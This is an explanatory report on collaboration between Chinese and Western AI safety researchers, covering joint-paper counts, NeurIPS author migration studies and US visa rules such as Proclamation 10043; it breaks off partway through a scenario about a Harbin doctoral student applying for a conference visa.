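# Research Ties Between Chinese and Western AI Safety Researchers

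## What the research ties are and how they are counted

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intended), evaluating what a system can and will do, making systems robust against errors and attacks, and managing severe risks such as AI helping people build weapons. Some researchers in China and the West do this work together. "The West" here means mainly the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union, though most of the available numbers cover only the United States.

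Scientists have kept up this contact while their governments had little of their own. In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Washington and Beijing let their official talks on AI safety lapse for two years before saying in 2026 that they would resume them. Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen less official meetings since 2023, she adds. Diplomats call such meetings Track II dialogues when the participants are experts who do not represent their governments, and Track 1.5 when officials join in a private capacity.

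### The ties and the groups behind them

The contact takes four main forms. Co-authorship is the easiest to trace, because a paper lists its authors and their institutions on its first page. Researchers also present papers and meet potential co-authors at conferences. The most important Western one is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, and foreign safety researchers now regularly attend the yearly World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. At a forum there in 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appeared alongside Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

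The movement of people is the oldest tie and probably the largest. For example, a student might earn a bachelor's degree in Beijing and a doctorate in California, then join an American company or return home to work for a Chinese one. Either way, the student keeps old classmates and supervisors as colleagues.

Joint projects are fewer. In these, people from both sides work on one document or programme with a shared plan, usually under a host both accept. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, has a steering committee of fourteen, with five members from Chinese organisations and six from North American ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of AI risk, has contributors including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and people from Oxford, Berkeley and the Alan Turing Institute in London.

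Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and links Chinese researchers with foreign ones, appears often in this report. Most of the technical safety work in China happens at much larger institutions with other priorities. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* names Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, among the largest, and describes them as government or government-backed institutions that do not focus mainly on safety. Both also build models. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest to a safety focus, with a dedicated safety programme. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, dates to February 2025. CnAISDA is a network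 with no staff of its own, so a foreign institute that wants to work with it in practice works with people employed at Tsinghua, BAAI and similar institutions.

The Western field is more scattered. Universities do much of the work, and two research centres have some of the oldest links with Chinese scientists: Berkeley, where Stuart Russell and Dawn Song teach, and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Governments run institutes that test models, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known. Small non-profit organisations such as Apollo Research in London study particular dangers, while charities such as the Future of Life Institute fund research and convene meetings. The companies that build the most capable models have their own safety teams, and many members of those teams grew up in China.

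### The rules that govern contact

A Chinese scientist needs a visa to study, work or attend a conference in the United States and most other Western countries. A consular officer can refuse the visa, or delay it for a security check that continues past the conference. Chinese state employers can also require their staff to ask permission before they travel.

Research security refers to rules meant to keep foreign governments from exploiting university research. American funding agencies require grant applicants to disclose foreign posts and foreign money, and several Western governments forbid or discourage work with particular Chinese universities, especially those with close ties to the military. The rules can also deter legal collaborations, since a professor may decide that a paper with a Chinese co-author isn't worth the paperwork and worry.

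Two American lists are easy to confuse, but they restrict researchers differently. One is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. Research intended for open publication falls outside export control, so the list does not by itself stop an American from writing a paper with someone at a listed institute.

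The other list is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list). An organisation on it loses access to any property it has under American jurisdiction, and Americans may do almost no business with it, including providing services. Suppose an American conference receives a paper from a Chinese laboratory. If the laboratory is on the Entity List, the organisers can have experts review the paper and can publish it, because this transfers nothing controlled. If it is on the SDN list, they have to consider whether reviewing the paper or selling its author a ticket counts as a service to a sanctioned party.

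These lists also affect how Chinese officials interpret the word "safety". Thorbecke thinks they fear that Washington could use AI safety as they have seen it use national security, to justify blacklists and export controls.

### Counting joint papers

WIRED, an American technology magazine, found that 141 of 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. DevX, a technology news site, reports that WIRED used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for the analysis.

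The number of joint papers at NeurIPS rose by seven between the two years, or about 5%, but the conference grew by 18%, so the joint share fell from about 3.0% (134 ÷ 4,497) to about 2.7% (141 ÷ 5,290). Had the share held steady, there would have been about 158 joint papers in 2025, 17 more than WIRED found. That gap is weak evidence of a decline in the share, because a yearly count of around 150 will vary by a dozen or so from chance alone, and two years are too few to show a trend. The safest reading is that joint work at NeurIPS was roughly flat while the conference grew.

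*How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (The National, 2025) reports that researchers in China and the United States co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers over a decade, more than any other pair of countries. Its data come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing. This total and the share of three in a hundred can both be right, because most papers in any field have authors from only one country, and China and the United States publish so much AI research that a small share of it is still more than any other pair writes together. The total covers ten years, including early ones before most of the present restrictions, so it cannot show whether the tie is now getting stronger or weaker.

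All these counts rely on affiliation, the institution printed under an author's name, which is an imperfect guide to who is working with whom. It can inflate the total, because one author with two affiliations is enough to make a paper count as a US–China collaboration. This happens when a professor holds posts at both Tsinghua and an American university, or when a doctoral student from Shanghai spends a year visiting Stanford and lists both institutions. Company affiliations can also be ambiguous. Microsoft has long run a large research laboratory in Beijing, and a paper from that laboratory with a Tsinghua co-author counts as joint if Microsoft is classified by its headquarters, but as purely Chinese if it is classified by the laboratory's location.

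More often, counting by affiliation probably misses a tie. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) updated a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 and found exactly 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. "Chinese-origin" here means that their first degree came from a university in China, the usual stand-in for birthplace. If one of them writes a paper with an American colleague, it appears in an affiliation count as a domestic American paper. WIRED's figure also covers only one pair of countries, so it excludes a paper by authors in Beijing and Oxford.

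Labelling errors can also distort the count, because so few of the papers are joint. A program that wrongly labelled one paper in a hundred as joint would add about 50, more than a third of the joint total.

The biggest gap for this subject is that WIRED's count of 141 papers covers all kinds of machine learning, from image generation to protein folding, and does not show how many dealt with safety.

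### Counting safety papers

ETO has made the most systematic attempt to count safety research by country. It trained a machine learning model to pick out safety papers from a very large collection of articles, and it publishes the totals. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls the definition of safety research "very broad" and the numbers estimates, because the model sometimes mislabels papers. The data exclude work published only in Chinese, and some articles lack information about where the authors work, which could affect the Chinese share in particular.

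The definition is broad. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of inputs unlike the training data as prominent clusters of work. A researcher who worries about losing control of advanced AI would regard some of this as a separate but related field.

The newest figures, in ETO's *AI safety* page, cover 2019 to 2024. Organisations in the United States contributed to 11,829 papers, 21% of the world total, and organisations in China to 6,772, or 12%. Germany is third with 2,588. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. Carnegie Mellon University leads individual institutions with 646 papers, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Tsinghua has the most papers in the most-cited tenth, 145 to Carnegie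 Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's papers in that group average more than twice as many citations.

Set side by side, ETO's three editions seem to show an American collapse.

| Years covered | US share of safety papers | Chinese share | US share of most-cited papers | Chinese share of most-cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
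| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

ETO's count of American safety papers fell between its middle and latest editions, probably because its collection or its classifier changed. The middle edition found about 45,000 safety papers, of which 30%, or some 13,500, had American authors. The latest found 11,829 American papers for a window that drops 2018 and adds 2024. With an unchanged collection and classifier, the count could fall only if Americans had published fewer safety papers in 2024 than in 2018, yet ETO's own table shows American output growing by two thirds between 2019 and 2024. The rough ranking still holds, with the United States first and China a clear second, and safety is still a small part of AI research in both. ETO put it at about 2% of all AI papers worldwide in its two earlier editions.

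None of this counts safety papers that Chinese and Western researchers wrote together, and there appears to be no recent published count of them. A crude guess is that about 900 of the 46,000 joint US–China papers of the past decade were on safety, by ETO's loose definition. This assumes that safety's share of joint papers is the same 2% as its share of AI papers in general. The true figure could be lower, because ETO finds Chinese authors less common in safety research than in other branches of AI, or higher, if people who care about safety look for partners abroad.

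Concordia AI keeps a narrower tally of what it calls frontier AI safety papers, which deal with the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives examples including work on making a language model unlearn dangerous knowledge, on its possible misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for "power-seeking" behaviour. The report found nearly 15 such papers a month from Chinese groups over the previous half-year, or about 180 a year. ETO's total for China averages more than 1,100 a year, at least six times as many.

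Monthly output has since risen by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia's 2026 report, as relayed by Thorbecke in The Korea Times. She doesn't give the totals, so output could have gone from 20 papers to 32 or from 50 to 80, and comparing two single months can overstate or understate the change. Still, growth of that size in ten months is hard to put down to noise alone, and it fits the steep rise in ETO's Chinese figures up to 2024. It means that Western safety researchers have more Chinese work to read, and more possible co-authors, than a year earlier. About one in ten papers in Concordia's database comes from Shanghai AI Lab, according to ChinaTalk. The 60% increase doesn't show how many papers have a Western co-author.

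## Where Chinese AI researchers work: the NeurIPS authors of 2019 and 2025

A Tsinghua graduate who now teaches at Berkeley may swap drafts with old classmates in Beijing and take on students they recommend, ties that don't appear in counts of joint papers. Since 2020, a few think-tank researchers have used NeurIPS author lists to track people like her. Their studies cover all of machine learning, but safety groups recruit from that pool, so the results give a rough idea of where a Chinese-trained safety researcher is likely to work.

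### The 2019 authors, six years on

The Paulson Institute, an American organisation that studies relations with China, ran the first study, the Global AI Talent Tracker, through its think tank MacroPolo. The team drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 that NeurIPS accepted in 2019. They looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn and on personal and university websites, and recorded where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. Chinese-origin researchers made up 29% of the authors. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reports that about 56% of these researchers were in the United States and 34% in China.

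In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese-origin authors who had studied or worked at American institutions in 2019. They used the same public sources as the original tracker, which Sheehan had worked on, to find where each author was in 2025. Of the 100, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

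Of the 87, 41 work in companies, 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. More than half of the 41 work for one of seven big technology firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Three of the 87 have founded start-ups in the United States.

The loss of 13 people in six years works out to a little over 2% a year, during a period when visas became harder to get and many Chinese scientists felt under suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang put the long-run stay rate of Chinese researchers who came for American doctorates at around 90%. With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed among all such NeurIPS authors could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. That range rules out a mass departure but is too wide to distinguish between no change and a modest decline.

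Two older counts gave similar results. MacroPolo found in 2020 that 88% of the Chinese researchers who finished graduate school in the United States had stayed to work and 10% had gone back. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied a group of leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad, in China or elsewhere. Its report *Voices of Innovation* found that 87% of them were still at American institutions in September 2022.

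Sheehan and Zhuang classified people by the location of their employer's headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could be among the 100, and still among the 87, without ever having left China. Someone at an American office of the Chinese internet company Tencent would count among the ten. Such cases are probably few, but in a sample of 100 each one changes the result by a percentage point.

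The ten who joined Chinese institutions have been influential for such a small group. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he wrote widely cited papers with some of the best-known people in the field. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Researchers like Yang still know their American co-authors after they return to China, and a Western researcher who wants to reach a Chinese company can start with those connections.

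### The authors of 2025

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment, took over the tracker. Carnegie China's first edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, came out in September 2026. Ma and Yang started with 5,823 papers and 25,677 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and traced 10,280 of those authors, about 40%. WIRED's lower total of 5,290 papers probably leaves out the conference's smaller tracks.

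*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ma and Yang used the career histories that authors enter on OpenReview, the website through which NeurIPS receives papers. They processed the histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results.

They found that China had overtaken the United States as a place of work. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 40.6% of the authors worked in China, up from 27.1% in 2022, and 34.2% worked in the United States, down from 46.4%.

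China's lead as a place of study is much wider. In 2025, 57% of the authors had a first degree from China and 13% had one from the United States. Of the Chinese graduates, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. The United States keeps 89% of its graduates and Europe 60%.

| NeurIPS year | Study | Authors traced | Working in the US | Working in China | First degree from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
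| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022 | Sheehan and Zhuang, citing the Paulson tracker | 867 | 42% | 28% | 47% |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 3,153 | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 34% | 41% | 57% |

The table has two rows for 2022 because Ma and Yang did not reuse the old Paulson numbers. They traced 3,153 authors from that year's conference, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. The Paulson team had 867 authors from 186 papers, and MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of seven percentage points. Carnegie's figures of 46% and 27% are within that margin of Paulson's 42% and 28%, so chance alone could explain the difference. A change of definition probably doesn't explain it, because the Paulson shares appear to go by the employer's headquarters. Counting Microsoft's Beijing staff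 as American should have made Paulson's American share higher than Carnegie's, but it is lower.

The United States led China by 14 or 19 points in 2022, depending on which row is used, and by 2025 China was ahead. Either way, the shift is too large for sampling error to explain.

### How most can stay while a smaller share comes

The two studies cover different groups, which helps explain how 87 of 100 Chinese researchers stayed at American institutions while China was overtaking the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already moved by 2019, many of whom now have professorships or senior jobs. Ma and Yang included everyone they could trace from a much newer conference. Many of its authors were probably undergraduates or still at school in 2019, and have since decided whether to go abroad.

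According to head counts in Hindustan Times, the number of Chinese-origin authors in the sample rose from 1,460 to 5,903, or from 46% of the total to 57%. If these graduates had been as likely to leave in 2025 as in 2022, China's share of the workforce would still have risen from 27% to about 34%. The rise in the share who stay, from 57% to 69%, accounts for the remaining seven points of the increase. So about half of the increase comes from Chinese universities producing more NeurIPS authors, which has little to do with American visa policy.

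The share of traced authors who were Chinese graduates working outside China fell from about 20% in 2022 to 18% in 2025, but the total number of NeurIPS authors rose from 9,617 to 25,677. If the traced authors are typical, the number of Chinese graduates at the conference who worked abroad rose from roughly 1,900 to 4,600. Some of that growth is due to NeurIPS accepting many more papers, but there is no sign so far that the Chinese-trained group in Western laboratories is shrinking. Among authors working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between the two conferences, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

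There is one piece of evidence that recent arrivals are less settled than the 2019 group. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese report on The Economist's analysis of more than 4,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors, says that the rate of return from abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. It does not say what the percentages are shares of. They are most likely shares of Chinese graduates who went abroad for graduate school, since the 12% is then close to the 10% that MacroPolo found for returns from the United States.

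That fits what people in the field describe. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA, a business news site, that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay in the United States and 30% go back to China. Chinese companies including Ant Group and Kuaishou had recruiting booths at NeurIPS. Ma says in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek report on his study, that one reason is pay, since salaries in China are now fairly close to those in Silicon Valley. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago researchers had to go to America to do the best work, but that this is no longer true.

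If the 28% is right, the high stay rate describes a generation that had mostly settled by 2019, and the next follow-up study may well find a lower one. More returnees would help joint research by giving Western researchers contacts inside Chinese institutions, but the number of potential returnees depends on Chinese students going abroad, and a growing share don't.

### The 30-to-1 ratio

Newspapers have quoted one number from the Carnegie China study more than the others, often loosely. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one person in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) calls this the "reverse move". A reader could easily take this to mean that 30 people left China that year for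 every one who moved there.

The Carnegie Endowment defines the ratio most clearly in its figure for 2022, when there were 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. The ratio includes people regardless of when they arrived, and origin again means the country of their first degree. It therefore leaves out Chinese graduates who returned home after, for example, a doctorate in the United States. These returnees are probably most of the researchers who move from the United States to China.

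The ratio also rests on very few people. About 1,830 of the Chinese graduates traced in 2025 worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean about 60 American-origin researchers in China. The same calculation for 2022 gives at most 14. A few more or fewer researchers would have changed the 2022 ratio of 46 to 1 considerably, so the fall from 46 to 30 is poor evidence of a trend.

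Some of those 60 are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then returned home, so the figure shows only that few people trained outside China work there. Hindustan Times reports that 97% of China's NeurIPS authors trained at home, while only 34% of those working in the United States took their first degree there. An American safety researcher and a Chinese colleague who know each other from a shared laboratory almost certainly worked together in the West.

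### DeepSeek's authors

The NeurIPS studies look mostly at where graduates go, while Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart started from a single Chinese employer, DeepSeek, whose open models surprised American competitors in early 2025. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, they examined the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They could establish the affiliations of 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share was about the same a year earlier, at 55.2%, when the study covered 223 authors and five papers.

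This supports Ma and Yang's finding. A Chinese company can now build leading models with a team in which most people have never worked or studied abroad. A Western researcher who meets a DeepSeek employee at a conference will usually be the first Western colleague that person has had.

Johnston and Zegart also report that most of the DeepSeek authors who trained in the United States went home. This doesn't conflict with the 87 in 100 who stayed at American institutions, because Johnston and Zegart sampled only people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, which excludes anyone who stayed at Google, for example. Their data therefore can't give a return rate for Chinese researchers in general. The same limit applies to their finding that a longer stay in America did not make people less likely to return, which rests on 13 people who had spent five years or more there.

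Eighty of the authors have held an American affiliation. They are the most cited group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China. They are the people at DeepSeek most likely to know someone at an American university or laboratory.

### What the counts miss

Sorting people by first degree misses some Chinese researchers and counts some foreigners as Chinese. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so the tracker counts her as American. Chinese families who can afford it often send their children abroad for college, and the studies miss those who went into AI research. A Malaysian who studied at Peking University would count as Chinese, as would anyone who took a first degree in Hong Kong, which MacroPolo included in China.

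Doctoral students are a larger complication. In 2020 MacroPolo included them among the researchers at American institutions, and Ma and Yang say they kept this method, so a student at Tsinghua probably counts as working in China. VnEconomy reports an estimate by the data company Digital Science that 47% of China's leading AI researchers are still students, against 30% in Western countries. Some students in China will take jobs abroad after they graduate, and some Chinese students now in America will go home, so the 69% includes people who haven't yet chosen where to work.

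Tracing people through self-written profiles also favours those who fill them in. According to Hindustan Times, the sample has too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang think this affects the trend for Europe but not for the United States or China. That is hard to check from outside, but there is some reason to doubt the American level, since nearly half of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 researchers work in companies. A shortage of industry profiles could also be part of the reason Peking University replaced Google as the top workplace in the tracker between 2022 and 2025.

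The Economist found that 51% of NeurIPS 2025 authors had a first degree from China, while Ma and Yang found 57%. Both samples include thousands of people, so the six-point gap must come from how each team chose and traced its authors rather than from chance. If The Economist's figure is more accurate, and its estimate that about 35% of researchers at American AI institutions are Chinese is also right, reweighting the Carnegie China figures puts China and the United States roughly level, at about 36% each. China's lead is therefore less certain than headlines suggest. The change since 2022 is much more certain, because the United States was far ahead then by every count.

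Policy changes also take several years to show up in all these studies. A fifth-year doctoral student at an American university who published at NeurIPS in 2025 chose that university in about 2021. *The American Dream Now Comes With a Survival Guide*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, cites an estimate by the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, that the United States has been issuing about a third fewer student visas than normal since it changed its rules in 2025. Few of the students who didn't come would have published at NeurIPS yet. If visa numbers stay low, the effect should begin to show in the author lists towards the end of the decade.

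### Chinese researchers in Western safety groups

MacroPolo and Carnegie China did not count safety researchers separately, and the nearest figures cover company teams that also do other work. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of Ma's Washington Post article, mentions a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. It also cites The Economist's finding that 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 have at least one degree from a Chinese university.

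On a safety team of twenty, those shares would mean three to ten people, compared with about seven at the NeurIPS average for American institutions. The spread between two large American companies shows how far a single team can be from that average. Safety teams may also draw on different networks, since some recruit through fellowships and non-profit programmes, which could attract fewer Chinese graduates than the usual route from a doctorate into industry.

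Someone could easily make a better estimate by taking the safety papers from NeurIPS and similar conferences, picking out the authors at Western institutions, and reading their career histories on OpenReview, as Ma and Yang did. This would cover university groups such as those at Berkeley and Mila well, but company safety teams less well, because they often publish on their own websites and never submit the work to a conference.

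## American visa rules for Chinese students and conference travellers

Most of the Chinese-trained researchers now at American universities and companies first came as students, on either an F visa, for students, or a J visa, for exchange visitors such as visiting doctoral students and postdocs. Someone coming only for a conference normally applies for a B-1 business visitor visa instead. The strictest American rule on Chinese researchers covers only F and J visas, so it can keep a student out of a doctoral programme without stopping her from applying to attend a three-day workshop.

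### Proclamation 10043

That rule dates from 29 May 2020, when *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended the entry of certain Chinese citizens coming to study or do research. It applies to those with a tie to an organisation in China that "implements or supports" the country's "military-civil fusion strategy", which the proclamation defines as Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the military. A person has such a tie if they study or work at the organisation, receive funding from it or do research on its behalf, or have ever done so.

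People coming for an undergraduate degree are exempt, as are green card holders and the spouses of American citizens and permanent residents. Officials can make exceptions in the national interest, or for fields of study that would not contribute to the strategy. The text does not require evidence that the applicant has done anything wrong. A bachelor's degree from a university linked to the strategy is enough to bar someone, even if they finished it ten years ago and have worked elsewhere since.

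The State Department has published no list of the universities the proclamation covers, according to Chodorow Law Offices, an immigration law firm that opposes the proclamation. The firm considers the likeliest candidates to be the "seven sons of national defense", universities with deep roots in the arms industry such as Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology, followed by universities on the Entity List, including Tianjin and Sichuan. The proclamation could be read much more broadly, because the State Department has said that more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for classified weapons research. Chodorow counts Tsinghua and Peking University among them. If consular officers refused everyone from those universities, hardly any Chinese safety group could send a doctoral student to America, but there are far too few refusals for officers to be doing so.

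Visa officers probably work from a shorter, unpublished list. In *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US*, Boston University tells students that officers may be basing refusals on where applicants earned their first degrees. The university expects the policy to affect only a small number of graduate students.

Safety researchers cannot rely on the exception for harmless fields. Someone who studies how to stop a chatbot from helping to build weapons could argue that the work does not help the Chinese military, but a State Department fact sheet lists AI as a covered field, and the government has not published which fields it has exempted.

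The proclamation stays in force until a president ends it. The Biden administration kept enforcing it, and it was still treated as current law in June 2026, when the Pentagon updated its list of "Chinese military companies" to 188 names. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that a tie to a listed company may now lead to a visa refusal. The Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers, on the ground that they are affiliated with China's industry ministry. Alibaba is suing to be removed. If consular officers use the list this way, a summer internship at a listed company could count against a machine learning student whose university has no defence ties. This is a lawyer's inference, and the State Department has not yet announced it as policy.

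### How many people it has kept out

Chodorow reports that the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under Proclamation 10043 by autumn 2020 and refused another 1,964 in fiscal year 2021, which ended that September. After that the department stopped giving a separate figure. Its yearly tables use a single line for all presidential proclamations that suspend entry, whatever the nationality. For temporary visa applicants, that line shows 1,209 findings of ineligibility in fiscal 2023 (*Table XIX*) and 1,102 in fiscal 2024 (*Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*). Those totals should include refusals under Proclamation 10043, so it probably accounted for no more than about 1,100 in 2024.

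That is well below what researchers expected. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), an article in the state-owned China Daily, cites an estimate by Georgetown's CSET that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year, about a fifth of new Chinese enrolments in American graduate programmes in science and engineering. Officers may have read the rule more narrowly than CSET assumed. Many students from the seven sons probably also stopped applying, and refusal statistics don't count them.

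Perhaps five of the 1,100 people refused each year are safety researchers. About 24% of Chinese students in America study mathematics or computer science, and the same share of the refusals would be roughly 260. The estimate of five assumes that all 260 work on AI and that 2% of them work on safety, the share ETO found for AI papers. The real number could easily be two or twenty, but it is small next to the thousands of Chinese students who get in.

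The rule also affects people already in the country. The PIE News, a trade publication on international education, describes a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transportation. She had lived in the United States since 2018, but when she went home to see her family, she could not get a visa to return. The refusal cited the proclamation, and she had to continue her course remotely. The American Council on Education told the publication that it understood the rule affected only a small number of graduate students. The Association of American Universities was more worried. After reports that officers were applying the rule very broadly, it and 40 other associations asked the State Department for a briefing.

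A case like hers gives other students a reason not to travel abroad. Revoking a visa does not by itself end a student's right to stay, as Chodorow explains, but a student who then leaves needs a new visa to come back. A Harbin graduate at Berkeley can therefore safely present a paper in San Diego, but if she presents one in Vienna, she might not be able to return to finish her doctorate.

### Threats, welcomes and court cases since 2025

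On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields", Fortune (2025) reported. He did not say which fields were critical, the Council on Foreign Relations notes. The State Department also promised closer scrutiny of all future visa applicants from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students*. That month the department suspended student visa interviews, and when it resumed them it began checking applicants' social media more widely, according to UA.News' *New international student enrollment in the US falls 18%*.

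There is little sign that officials then revoked Chinese visas on a large scale. *US State Department revokes 6,000 student visas* (Faguy, 2025) reports that the State Department told the BBC in August 2025 it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas. That figure covers all nationalities and is about half a percent of the foreign students in the country. The department said it revoked the visas because students had overstayed or broken the law, and that assault, drunk driving, burglary and "support for terrorism" accounted for the vast majority of the violations.

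A week later Trump said he would allow 600,000 Chinese students into American universities, more than twice as many as the country had. The Associated Press (2025) reported that this surprised his supporters and added to the confusion about what the administration wanted. In November Trump told Fox News that halving foreign enrolment would "destroy" the university system, according to The PIE News' *Trump defends Chinese students in the US* (2025). His argument was mostly about tuition fees. None of this changed Proclamation 10043, so a Beihang graduate applying for a doctorate still faced the same bar.

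In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, if the worker was outside the United States. The immigration service later said that students changing status inside the country were exempt. The fee therefore most affects people hired directly from abroad, such as a researcher in Beijing. OpenAI or Google could afford it for a researcher they badly wanted, but a safety non-profit with ten staff probably could not. The order would expire after twelve months unless the President extended it.

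In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a rule that would have admitted F and J visitors, who can now stay for as long as their programme lasts, for at most four years at a time. Many doctorates take five or six years, so students would have had to ask DHS for an extension before finishing, and could not have appealed a refusal within the department. According to the National Law Review's *Court Postpones DHS Fixed-Term Admission Rule for F, J, and I Nonimmigrants*, commenters gave evidence that nearly half of current foreign students might not have enrolled under such a system.

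A federal judge in Massachusetts postponed the rule one day before it was due to take effect. The National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended "Duration of Status"* reports that the court struck it down on 16 November 2026. The court found that the department had not properly weighed the costs or supported its national-security reasons. The old system stays in place unless a higher court reverses the decision.

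Another proposal, made by DHS in October 2026, could matter more to new graduates. It would charge up to $100,000 for each foreign student a college recommends for Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets graduates work in their field for up to three years. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* reports that many colleges say they could not afford the fee. Chinese doctoral graduates who join Western safety teams often start on OPT, before any H-1B visa.

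### Fewer Chinese students

Chinese enrolment in the United States peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. By the 2025–26 academic year it had fallen by nearly a third to 254,458, which was 4% below the year before, according to the Institute of International Education's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). That total includes 61,545 people who have finished their studies and are working under Optional Practical Training (OPT), according to Hindustan Times' *India remains top source of international students in US, but numbers drop*. Chinese graduate students number 114,043, down 5.1% in a year.

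Refusals under the proclamation explain little of the drop. Even 2,000 a year for six years would come to 12,000 people, about a tenth of it. The pandemic, the cost of an American degree and the improvement of Chinese universities probably contributed more, though nobody can count the students who were deterred by news of refusals and applied elsewhere, such as to Singapore.

Visas better explain the most recent losses. In an autumn 2026 survey of more than 800 colleges, 88% of those reporting a decline in foreign students cited the visa application process. These are the colleges' own explanations, though, and admissions staff have good reason to blame the federal government before their own fees. Foreign doctoral numbers have held up so far, rising by 3% across all nationalities in 2025–26, while master's numbers fell by 22%. The doctoral figure matters more for joint safety work because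 doctoral students do most of the research.

### From an invitation to a decision

Suppose a third-year doctoral student at Harbin Institute of Technology works on making language models refuse dangerous requests. In December, a research group in Berkeley invites her to a three-day safety workshop in March. To attend, she needs a US visa and, under Chinese rules, her university's permission.

She applies for a B-1 visa because she will attend meetings, and won't study or take a research post. Proclamation 10043 therefore doesn't apply to her, even though Harbin is one of the seven sons. She fills in an online form, pays the fee and books an interview at an American consulate.

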